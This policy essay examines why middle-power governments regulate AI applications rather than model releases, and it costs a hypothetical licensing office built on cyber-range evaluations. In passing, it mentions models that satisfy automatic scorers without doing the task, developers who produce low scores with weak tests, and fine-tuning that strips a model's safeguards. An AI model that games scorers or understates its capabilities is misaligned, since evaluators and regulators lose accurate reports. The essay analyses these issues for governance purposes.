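# Limited regulatory capacity and why middle powers avoid restricting AI model release

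## What a state needs in order to restrict a model's release

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, the large systems that can write, program and analyse across many fields. People in every other country use these models too, and their governments can regulate either the model and its developer, known as the model layer, or the products and uses that others build on top, known as the application layer. Most of these governments have worked on the application layer, and few try to control whether a model is released.

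Middle powers may avoid restricting model releases because they lack the means. Too few of their officials can test a model, their law may not bind a company on another continent, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. This explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims about what a government needs, and those claims depend on the kind of release the government is trying to stop.

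### Open weights and closed access

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it responds to an input. Under closed access, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. It can refuse a request, suspend an account or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, uses "open-weight" only for models whose weights anyone can download, modify and fine-tune (train further on new data). It distinguishes this from "open source", which traditionally means that the code, data and methods are also public, so that outsiders can rebuild the model from scratch. Many AI releases described as open leave out the training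 data or the full code.

The weights matter most to a regulator because anyone who has them can fine-tune away the developer's safeguards at little cost. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it. Licence terms don't help much either. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but the models were allegedly used in Chinese military work. In their July 2025 report, Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model, so their case for caution rests more on where capabilities are heading than on past harm.

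### Four ways to restrict a release

A release restriction is a rule that forbids, delays or sets conditions on making a model available. One form is a licence, where the developer submits the model to officials and can't publish it until they have examined and approved it. Medicines are licensed this way. *Governing Lipitor and Listerine* (Bach and Newman, 2008) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration put every drug meant for the American market through the same approval protocol, wherever its maker was, and inspected foreign factories that produced for American consumers. The agency didn't need general authority over foreign companies, because it controlled entry to a market they wanted.

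A government can ask for less by requiring tests only of models above a compute threshold, the amount of training computation, counted in operations, at which a legal duty begins. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found two jurisdictions that tie duties to such a threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as carrying systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise, and the developer must put it through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). South Korea set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and its duties apply only if the model also meets a state-of-the-art test and a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore carry the extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea. The EU's AI Office,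 which enforces the EU duty, supervises models after they reach the market and does not license them beforehand.

Under staged access, the developer opens a model to selected testers, then to paying customers, and publishes the weights last or never. Özcan and colleagues propose something similar, with the degree of openness depending on demonstrated safety. They address the proposal to developers and evaluators as well as governments, but a state could make it mandatory.

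To ban something, a state must define what it is banning, and existing law offers little to copy. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. None includes a capability threshold for when it takes effect, so a developer could not tell from its test results whether the rule applied.

These forms ask quite different things of a state:

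| Form of restriction | What officials must judge | Whom they must be able to compel | Effect once weights are public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence before publication | Whether this particular model is safe enough | The developer, before release | None on existing copies |
| Testing duty above a threshold | Whether the model crosses the line; more if they check the results | The developer | None on existing copies; results may warn others |
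| Staged access | Whether the evidence justifies the next stage | The developer and anyone hosting the model for it | No way back to an earlier stage |
| Outright ban | Which models belong to the forbidden class | The developer, or hosts and users at home | Copies remain; hosting or using them can still be illegal |

Licensing is the most demanding option for officials, who have to reach a defensible decision on each model. A compute threshold is much less demanding at release, because someone only has to verify how much compute was used to train the model, but it is also a cruder test.

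### Which states count as middle powers

Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, finds no agreed definition of "middle power", nor agreed criteria or a list of members. He traces the term to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat who placed a class of self-sufficient states between the great and the small. He then describes how Australian and Canadian diplomats and academics revived it after the Second World War to claim a role for their countries in the United Nations. Some obvious candidates might refuse the label: India expects to be a great power, Brazil prefers "major" or "emerging", and France and the UK are former great powers that kept their seats on the Security Council. Higgott (2026) complains that leaders praise middle powers "sometimes without the slightest conceptual understanding" of the term. Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, argue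 for treating it as a historical concept that no longer applies to the real world.

Writers on AI use the term "middle power" more narrowly. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the US and China in AI but still aim to influence how others develop, deploy and govern it. This definition depends partly on a country's ambition, which is hard to check. Schwab and colleagues instead define a middle power as a jurisdiction that currently hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate models at the point of creation, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how people deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. Wealth is not a criterion, so Kenya and Nigeria can be in the same group as France and Japan.

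The definition of a middle power by position suits the question of release best, though it is imperfect. Schwab and colleagues use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, taken from a Californian statute, to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but published estimates put both companies below the threshold. France and Canada therefore count as middle powers, even though each has a developer fully within reach of its law. They lack power over the most capable models at the source. Schwab and colleagues write that each middle power must govern companies "it cannot license or tax", but their own evidence shows that this is too strong for the EU. The AI Act imposes binding duties, backed by fines, on providers of models with systemic risk, and by their criterion every frontier developer is foreign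 to the EU.

### A survey of what these states have enacted

Much of the evidence on what middle powers have done comes from that same working paper, dated August 2026. It covers the EU and nineteen states (Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the UK). The researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators for primary texts published up to 30 July 2026. They kept 101 instruments, including statutes, guidance, national strategies and bills that have not passed. From these they extracted every passage on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models and verifying claims about them, prohibiting things and watching for breaches, or reporting serious incidents. They found 382 positive provisions, meaning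 passages that impose, recommend or set up something, of which 85 are binding. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded a confirmed absence (205 in all) to distinguish states with no rule from states nobody had checked. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

The survey records the powers a public body holds on paper. It does not record whether the body has the staff, budget or technical skill to use them, so it can show a lack of authority but not a lack of expertise. It also excludes defence and national security, where some controls on release might well sit. None of its four areas is specifically about restricting release, and a licensing rule would most likely appear as an evaluation duty or a conditional ban. The sample is purposive, and Schwab and colleagues warn against generalising from it. They also based their categories partly on the EU's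 AI Act, which helps make the EU's regulation look complete.

The paper is also a draft, and it contradicts itself in one place. According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the chapter on evaluation counts Article 30 of Korea's AI Framework Act as one. The team lacked strong Korean and relied on AI-assisted translation with expert checks, so anyone using the Korean entries should consult the statute.

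### Expertise, authority and leverage

Regulatory capacity is a state's ability to make a rule work. Bach and Newman developed the concept to explain why, in international trade and finance, some governments manage to spread their rules abroad while others with markets of similar size don't. *Even Giants Need a Club* (Bach and Newman 2005) draws its evidence from securities regulation and data protection. Between 1983 and 1991 the American securities market fell from almost five times the combined size of the main European markets to less than twice, yet over the same period US regulators began deliberately exporting their rules, with great success. From the late 1990s the ratio held steady at around two and a half, but European influence grew anyway. Market size alone clearly didn't explain these changes in influence. A version of the argument also appeared in the *Journal of European Public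 Policy* (Bach and Newman 2007).

Their answer is that a large market gives a state only latent power, which its institutions have to activate. They break capacity into regulatory expertise (trained staff, money, experience), coherence (one body clearly in charge) and the statutory authority to impose sanctions, and they multiply the three instead of adding them:

capacity = expertise × coherence × sanctioning authority

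If a state's scores for expertise, coherence and authority are multiplied together, a zero on any one makes the product zero. Suppose, with invented scores between 0 and 1, that one state has 0.9 for expertise, 0.9 for coherence and 0.2 for authority, and another has 0.6 on all three. The first state has the higher sum, 2.0 to 1.8, but the lower product, 0.16 to 0.22. Multiplying the scores is a modelling choice that Bach and Newman defend on intuition, but it fits the subject well. A testing institute that finds a dangerous model can't restrict its release if it has no power to give orders, and Schwab and colleagues report that none of the evaluation institutes they recorded outside the EU has enforcement powers.

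Restricting release calls for a slight rearrangement of these parts. Expertise stays as it is. Legal authority covers both the power to sanction and the question of who holds it, so coherence goes in there. Enforcement leverage is whatever the developer stands to lose, and for that the size of the market comes back in. Bach and Newman keep size outside capacity, but they explain how the two interact: size sets how much resistance could cost, and capacity sets how likely the penalty is. In symbols (theirs is an argument in words), a target gives way when

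*c* < *p* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of complying, *p* the probability that the regulator detects the breach and punishes it, and *L* the loss if it does, which at worst is exclusion from the market. A small country can have excellent officials and a high *p* and still fail because *L* is tiny. A developer that gives its weights away for nothing may have little to lose in the first place. The theory grew out of disputes between the US and Europe, the two largest markets there are, so applying it to Singapore or Kenya is an extrapolation.

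### Unable or unwilling

A state can also have capacity and not use it. Bach and Newman allow for this in their study of medicines, where the market coordinates itself if the jurisdictions that could regulate choose not to. In the 2005 paper, they leave out motives and ask only what determines a state's influence once it has decided to seek it. An observer can't use their theory to tell whether a government that did nothing was incapable or uninterested, because there is no rule in either case.

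A state that has the means to restrict release but declines to do so is evidence against the capacity explanation, and so, less directly, is a state that lacks the means but tries anyway. Kenya scores lowest of the twenty states on Schwab and colleagues' composite measure of national weight, yet Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on developers in the sample. Neither bill has passed, so they are evidence only of what their drafters wanted.

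Capacity is also partly a result of earlier choices. Bach and Newman point out that governments can decide to build it up, and that this takes time. A government that never wanted to regulate models would have had no reason to hire people who can test them. Ten years later, the lack of testers constrains the minister of the day, even though it resulted from an earlier preference not to regulate.

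### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the capacity explanation runs:

1. To restrict a release, a state must be able to judge which models are dangerous.
2. It must have power over the developer.
3. The restriction must still hold after copies of the model exist.
4. Middle powers lack some or all of these abilities.
5. They can reach the people and companies that use AI on their own territory.

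Therefore they regulate use and leave release alone.

Premise 4 rests on the three requirements before it. A state needs all three abilities, so lacking any one is enough to keep it from restricting a release. An opponent who refutes a single requirement therefore only weakens the argument. For example, a state might not need to judge danger itself if it can adopt another regulator's verdict or use a compute count instead. A shortage of testers would then no longer support premise 4, which would have to rest on distant developers and uncontrollable copies.

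Rejecting the need for power over the developer weakens the argument more. Perhaps a state could act against websites that host the weights, or against domestic firms that run them. Premise 4 would then no longer depend on the developer being abroad, and premise 5 would count against the argument, because power over people at home would be a way to enforce a release restriction. Someone who rejects premise 3 might say that a delay of a few months is worthwhile even if the weights eventually get out. Premise 3 hardly matters for closed models, since the developer holds the only copy (barring theft) and can switch it off, so the argument about them depends only on expertise and power over the developer. If all three requirements are rejected, premise 4 has no content left, and premise 5 shows only that regulating use is possible.

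Premise 4 can also be true of some states and false of others, in which case the argument explains only some governments. Premise 5 is independent of the first four. If they were all true without it, the natural prediction would be that a state regulates nothing.

The argument needs two assumptions that are not on the list. The first is that these governments would restrict releases if they could, which is not among the five premises. The second is that regulating use takes less capacity than regulating release. This is not obvious, since a health regulator judging a diagnostic tool built on a foreign model needs some of the same expertise as an official judging the model itself.

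Anton Leicht, an analyst whose position Schwab and colleagues describe, argues that middle powers should work on how people deploy models. He considers EU enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile, and he argues that international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. His argument depends almost entirely on middle powers' lack of leverage over developers, so it would hold even if they all had first-rate testing institutes. Schwab and colleagues reply that most of what these states have legislated already follows his advice. They suggest that the focus on applications was deliberate, though perhaps adopted for different reasons, and not a failed attempt to govern models. If they are right, premise 4 may be true of many middle powers without explaining what they did.

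## What testing a model for a release licence involves

A body that licenses model releases has to establish what each model can do at its best, what it could do after other people alter it, how much risk its release would add to the models already in circulation, and whether the result crosses a threshold set in advance. Much of the public evidence on how hard this is comes from two evaluators that do not issue licences. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that has tested advanced models since 2023, and METR is a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own.

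### Finding a model's best performance

A model's score can depend heavily on how many tokens (fragments of words) the tester lets it use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to twelve models on seven sets of tasks with token caps ten to a thousand times higher than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, a test built from medical conversations, a far larger increase in tokens added 0.3 points. On AISI's hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens.

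When a model fails a test, that shows only that it failed within the test's token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of the hacking tasks a frontier model can complete four times out of five, from roughly 2 hours of expert work to 14. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a test with a fixed limit underestimates each generation by more than the last.

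A regulator that underestimates a hosted model can correct the mistake because the developer still controls the model, but once the weights are public, the first estimate has to remain valid permanently, even as budgets grow. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, though he was unsure that this would continue. At the slowest rate, a run that costs $85 on the day of the licence would cost about $1 two years later.

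Open-weight models are also harder to run. The developer of a hosted model provides a working service, but to test an open model METR first has to find a company that runs it correctly and doesn't keep METR's confidential test data.

### Ten attempts at one network

AISI's best-known test is a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines that the model has to break into. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. No model finished the test when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens.

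Claude Mythos Preview, from the American developer Anthropic, was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* records that in April 2026 it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. AISI then received a later version of the model, and in May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts.

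Suppose the April version's true success rate was 30%. A tester who ran it once would probably have seen it fail and might have concluded that it couldn't do the task. With five attempts, about one tester in six would see no successes (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). With ten, about one in 35 would see none.

Ten attempts per version give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this wide would appear more than a third of the time, so the results on this range alone don't show that the later version was better. On AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, the April version could not finish, while the May version finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Together, the results on the two ranges make an improvement likely.

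A licensing body would have to run each test many times. Its licence would also have to name a version, because AISI found that the estimate can change between versions of the same model without any new release. The body couldn't safely rely on a predecessor's results either, since AISI found that newer models did worse than the ones before them on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

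The range also made attacks easier, because it had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

### Strong evaluators run out of tests

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, and only five of them take a skilled person 16 hours or longer, The Decoder reported. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR (2026) had timed people on just five and estimated the rest. According to a separate METR (2026) note, no task is longer than 30 hours, and the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is often a factor of two either way. When Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale in May 2026, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

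AISI also has too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models. Only six tasks in its narrow hacking suite take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI keeps a low cap of 2.5 million tokens for its trend estimates partly because, without it, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

AISI responded by building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a well-secured company network with no deliberately planted route in. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI took five months to build it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.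 The Engadget article also quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, saying that he had expected the range to last much longer.

AISI called these results a floor, but they also overstate the models' abilities in one respect. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). One of the best-equipped public evaluators spent five months producing a test that contained a configuration error and distinguished between one year's models for about as long as it took to run.

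Even AISI can test closed models only because developers let it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that both companies might stop allowing this. AISI's December report still included OpenAI's models, so any break with OpenAI was not complete. Anyone can test an open-weight model after publication, but that is too late for a licence.

### What the model can do after others alter it

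When a company offers a model as a hosted service, an examiner can test the version customers will use, including its filters. AISI switched off the safeguards of the OpenAI models for the Zero Energy tests, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not describe the public versions. For open weights, the version without safeguards is the one that matters, because somebody will make it. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count hundreds of versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss that have had their safeguards removed since its release in 2025.

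Besides removing a model's refusals, someone can train it further to make it better at a harmful task, so the examiner has to estimate a capability that the submitted file doesn't yet have. OpenAI tried to do this before it published gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. The altered model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" danger level in both fields. An internal advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model fell short of "High", according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

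A licensing body that wanted to repeat OpenAI's test would need the weights before publication, hardware to train on, and people who know both the subject and the training methods. It would also need secure premises, because it would be creating the kind of model it exists to keep off the market. Its best result would still be only a lower bound on what the model could be trained to do. OpenAI used what it called its own "field-leading" training tools, so a ministry that got a low score with ordinary tools would learn less from it than OpenAI did.

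### How much risk the release adds

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. A model that can help with a dangerous task adds little risk if anyone can already download one that helps just as much. OpenAI assessed the marginal risk of gpt-oss and found that on most of its biology evaluations, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier.

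The calculation requires someone to keep testing the other models too, under the same conditions. Özcan and colleagues describe the standard as a moving target and object that OpenAI set it internally with no outside check. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

When regulators compare each new model with the best one already public, small increases can add up. If a regulator approves any model no more than 5% better than that baseline, ten approvals at the limit raise it by 63%, though no single step looks large. Withdrawing a hosted model can lower the baseline again, but published weights stay in it.

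People can also disagree about which models belong in the baseline. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the release of the model's weights, which had been announced for the end of July. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking but beat GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested until then. Publishing the weights would seem to add no hacking capability if the baseline includes closed models, but it would add some if the baseline includes only models people could already download. Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't block the testers' requests for help with attacks.

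### Whether the result crosses the line

Middle powers' existing prohibitions contain no capability threshold that a licensing body could copy. Developers have set their own, such as OpenAI's "High" level, but the body would need one that a court could apply.

Suppose a law refused a licence to any model that completes The Last Ones in at least half its attempts. The April version of Mythos Preview, which completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, would get a licence, and the May version, which completed it in 6 of 10, would not. Both confidence intervals include 50%, so the public could fairly dispute the approval and the developer the refusal. More runs would narrow the intervals. The law could instead set the limit at hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. By AISI's estimates, a current frontier model stays below that limit with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and passes it with a cap of 50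 million, so the legislature would in effect have to write the token cap into the law.

A regulator with doubts about a hosted model can issue a temporary licence or attach conditions and review the decision in six months, but it can only approve or refuse the publication of a model's weights. For this reason, Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that open weights will probably need a separate safety regime, though he opposes banning them.

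### Testing one application in a known setting

Regulators who test an application know what the system is for, which tools it can use and what a correct answer looks like. *CFAgentBench* (2026) contains 40 construction finance tasks, such as deciding whether to hold back a payment because a contractor's insurance papers are missing. Running all the tasks five times cost $0.78 to $2.98 for each open-weight model tested. Processing the same amount of text with Anthropic's models would cost about $12 to $57.

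That small budget was enough to find a serious weakness. The best agent scored 0.67 on single runs but 0.38 when it had to succeed in all five, and none of the three agents reliably handled the insurance checks, which a person does quickly. An employer who learns this can keep a human in charge of payments. The examiner of a general-purpose model has no such list of uses and can't assume that anyone will check the model's work.

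Extra computing also matters less in some bounded settings. McFadyen and colleagues found that every model's performance on the medical conversations levelled off within the usual computing budget, probably because a model can't check its answers there as it can when it runs code. Some applications are more complex, and a tool that acts on its own across a hospital's systems would be much harder to test than a payment check.

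### Four to seven months

How quickly open models catch up with closed ones determines how long a licensing body has to prepare. In July 2026, AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

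The estimate comes from 70 short tasks and a set of cyber ranges. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February, and on the ranges it matched one from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, one of the ranges, it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier that was already behind the frontier at the time, so its lag there was evidently longer than the headline estimate. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also warns that the figures cover only hacking and don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made.

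A licensing office has four to seven months after a closed model first shows a worrying ability to design a test for that ability, decide how much of it is too much, and find people who can run the test on an altered model. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. An office that started on the first day and worked at AISI's speed would finish at about the time the first open-weight applicant arrived, with little time left to write the rule the test is meant to support. The lag does let the office practise on the closed model first, if its developer grants access.

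### A year of licence applications, costed

Published evaluation costs vary widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one AI agent through eight benchmarks at roughly $800. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives about $9,500 for a single run of PaperBench, in which an agent must reproduce twenty research papers. The article also reports about $40,000 for a comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks, each run once, and estimates that running each eight times would cost roughly $320,000. It lists safety institutes among the bodies that now run out of money before they reach the limits of their technical ability.

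What follows is an illustration, limited to hacking. These inputs are sourced:

- AISI runs each model up to ten times on each of two ranges, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and has 96 narrow tasks, which it can run five times each with up to 50 million tokens. That makes 26 billion tokens for one version of one model.
- A range run of 100 million tokens cost AISI's comparison models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) about $85.
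- METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model.
- AISI's newest range took five months to build.

The remaining figures are assumptions. The office receives 12 applications a year and tests three versions of each model: the one submitted, one the office has altered and one later update. It also tests four existing models for the baseline. Testing each version takes five people two weeks, and altering a model takes four people four weeks. A team of six builds two ranges a year, and six more people handle law, security and casework. Each person works 44 weeks a year and costs $180,000 including overheads. Every run uses its full token allowance, which overstates the computing bill.

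| Item | Working | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing, applications | 12 × 3 versions × 26 billion tokens | $796,000 |
| Computing, baseline models | 4 × 26 billion tokens | $88,000 |
| Running and checking tests | 40 versions × 5 people × 2 weeks | 9.1 person-years |
| Altering submitted models | 12 × 4 people × 4 weeks | 4.4 person-years |
| Building new ranges | 2 × 6 people × 5 months | 5 person-years |
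| Law, security and casework | Fixed | 6 person-years |
| Total | 24.5 people plus computing | about $5.3 million |

Staff make up more than four-fifths of the total cost. The computing cost is less certain than the staff cost. It would be about $12,000 at DeepSeek V4-Pro's price of $1.19 per 100 million tokens, and about $2.4 million at the rate implied by the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy ($168 for 73 million tokens). In 2025 Cottier guessed that thorough and timely evaluation costs perhaps millions of dollars a year, which fits the upper end of that range.

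The total leaves out biological and chemical risks, the computing needed to alter the models, and any premium a government has to pay to hire people whom AI companies also want. The money is modest for a rich state, but 25 people with these skills may be much harder to find. A small country with few applicants needs fewer people but pays more per decision, because somebody still has to build the ranges and test the baseline models. With three applications a year instead of twelve, the same assumptions give about 15 people and $3.0 million, or $1 million per application instead of $440,000.

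Under the same assumptions, the first decision would come about eight weeks after an application arrives, with four weeks to alter the model and two weeks to test each of the two versions. A mandatory wait of that length would extend AISI's four to seven months to roughly six to nine, as long as nobody published an equivalent model elsewhere in the meantime.

### Developers' evidence and compute counts

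Instead of doing all this work itself, a licensing body could require the developer to submit evidence for it to judge, or it could hire outside evaluators. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss suggests that a developer's own evidence may be better than anything a small agency could produce, since OpenAI had the training tools and the specialists. This is a good objection to the staffing figures above, because leaving the altering and most of the runs to developers would relieve the office of well over half of the technical work in the table.

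It would still need people who can tell a serious test from a weak one. A developer that wants a licence benefits from a low score, and a tight token cap or a weak attempt at altering the model will produce one without any falsified numbers. An examiner therefore has to check whether the score was still rising when the test stopped, how many attempts the model had, and which models the developer chose for comparison. Some of this requires reading transcripts. METR's reviewers look for runs in which the model satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the task, and they recheck by hand what the software flags as suspicious. Spot checks cost less, at $850 for ten range runs of $85 each. Four or five experienced evaluators could probably do all this for a dozen applications.

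The evidence a licensing body needs may also not exist. Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. The body could refuse to consider applications that lack such an assessment, but only if it already knew what a proper one should contain.

A compute threshold like the EU's or South Korea's needs even fewer people, but they need auditing expertise. They have to know what counts towards the training total (further training after the main run, for example) and whether the declared number is plausible for a model of that size and quality. Someone also has to adjust the threshold as training methods improve.

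The count is crude partly because it leaves out how much a user will spend on running the model, which AISI estimates can be the difference between a two-hour task and a fourteen-hour one. Özcan and colleagues similarly describe size as an imperfect proxy for risk, though some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models are about 400 times larger than others and clearly need different treatment. With a handful of auditors, the office can use a threshold to separate large models from small ones, but it needs evaluators to refuse a particular model because it is dangerous.

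## What the national institutes have: staff, money, access and powers

The licensing office costed above would need about 25 people and $5.3 million a year, and would test only for hacking. A government would probably build such an office out of its AI safety institute, the public body that tests and studies advanced AI models. The institutes' official names vary. Singapore gave the job to its existing Digital Trust Centre, France has an AI Evaluation Centre, and Canada has renamed its institute Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAMES). In February 2025, the UK's technology secretary renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as weapons development, cyber-attacks and fraud.

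### Staff and money

Only the UK's funding figures are recent. Most of the others are for 2024 and come from two comparisons, Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* and the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. The Australian figures come from a personal blog, hey.paris. "No figure" in the table means none of these sources gives one, although the government may have published it elsewhere.

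| Body | Founded | Staff | One-off or fixed-term money | Annual budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Over 30 technical staff | £100 million at launch; £120 million more announced in October 2026 | 2024/25 level promised until 2030; no figure |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Many part-time; no total | No figure | No figure |
| Korea's safety institute | Introduced May 2024 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
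| Singapore Digital Trust Centre | 2022; safety institute since 2024 | No figure | S$50 million grant from 2022 | No figure |
| Canada's AAMES | November 2024 | No figure | C$50 million over five years | About C$10 million if spread evenly |
| France's AI Evaluation Centre | 2024 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| India's safety institute | No date | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025, to open in early 2026 | Recruiting in late 2025 | A$29.9 million | No figure |
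| EU AI Office | 2024 | No figure | €46.5 million for set-up, moved from existing budgets | No figure |

Digital Watch treats the UK's £100 million as the institute's funding up to 2030, which would be roughly £15 million a year. The Centre for Future Generations describes it as the initial investment and adds a separate promise to keep yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030, which could be much more. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* both report the extra £120 million without a period, so it could cover one year or five. Even without that extra money, the UK's £100 million is more than twice the next largest sum in the table.

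The smaller budgets could still pay for an office like the one costed above. Canada's C$10 million a year is about US$7 million, and Australia's A$29.9 million, about US$20 million, would run the office for almost four years. But both institutes have other work that would go unfunded if they spent everything on hacking tests. Canada's money also funds academic research, and Australia was advertising for people to cover weapons misuse, loss of control, influence operations and wider systemic risks as well as hacking.

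Staff numbers are the most serious gap in the table, because people were the scarce item in the costing. The only figure is for the UK, which has over 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, according to the Australian blog. The hypothetical office needed 18 or 19 technical people for hacking alone. If the UK's total is close to 30, that work would take more than half of its technical staff.

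Akiko Murakami, the executive director of Japan's institute, said in 2024 that many of its members, including some of its leaders, work there part-time and keep their jobs in industry. Digital Watch sees this as an advantage because they stay up to date. The arrangement probably does help with writing guidance, but it would be a problem for licensing, because an examiner might work for the applicant's competitor or customer.

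The EU AI Office started slowly. The Centre for Future Generations found that more than 104 days after the Office's launch, it had neither a head of its safety unit nor a chief scientist. By day 81, the UK's body had hired people with a combined fifty years' experience at frontier labs. The difference came from how the two were set up and supported, not from wealth. The UK created a new body, ran it like a start-up and gave it the prime minister's support, while the EU added the task to an organisation it had designed to enforce a law. The findings about the Office date from 2024 and are a poor guide to its strength now.

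### Who can give orders

Schwab and colleagues also recorded the legal powers of 144 public bodies that appear in the instruments they collected. Governments created 31 of these specifically for AI, and only four of the 31 have enforcement powers: the EU AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that has only been proposed in a bill. Of all 144 bodies, 48% have enforcement powers, which implies that about 65 of the 113 older institutions do. The people who understand AI models therefore mostly work for bodies that cannot issue fines.

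Nine bodies in the survey count as dedicated AI regulators, but five have no enforcement powers: the British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian institutes. Schwab and colleagues then widened the count to every safety or evaluation institute they had found, which added Singapore, Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France. Of the eleven jurisdictions with such a body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings.

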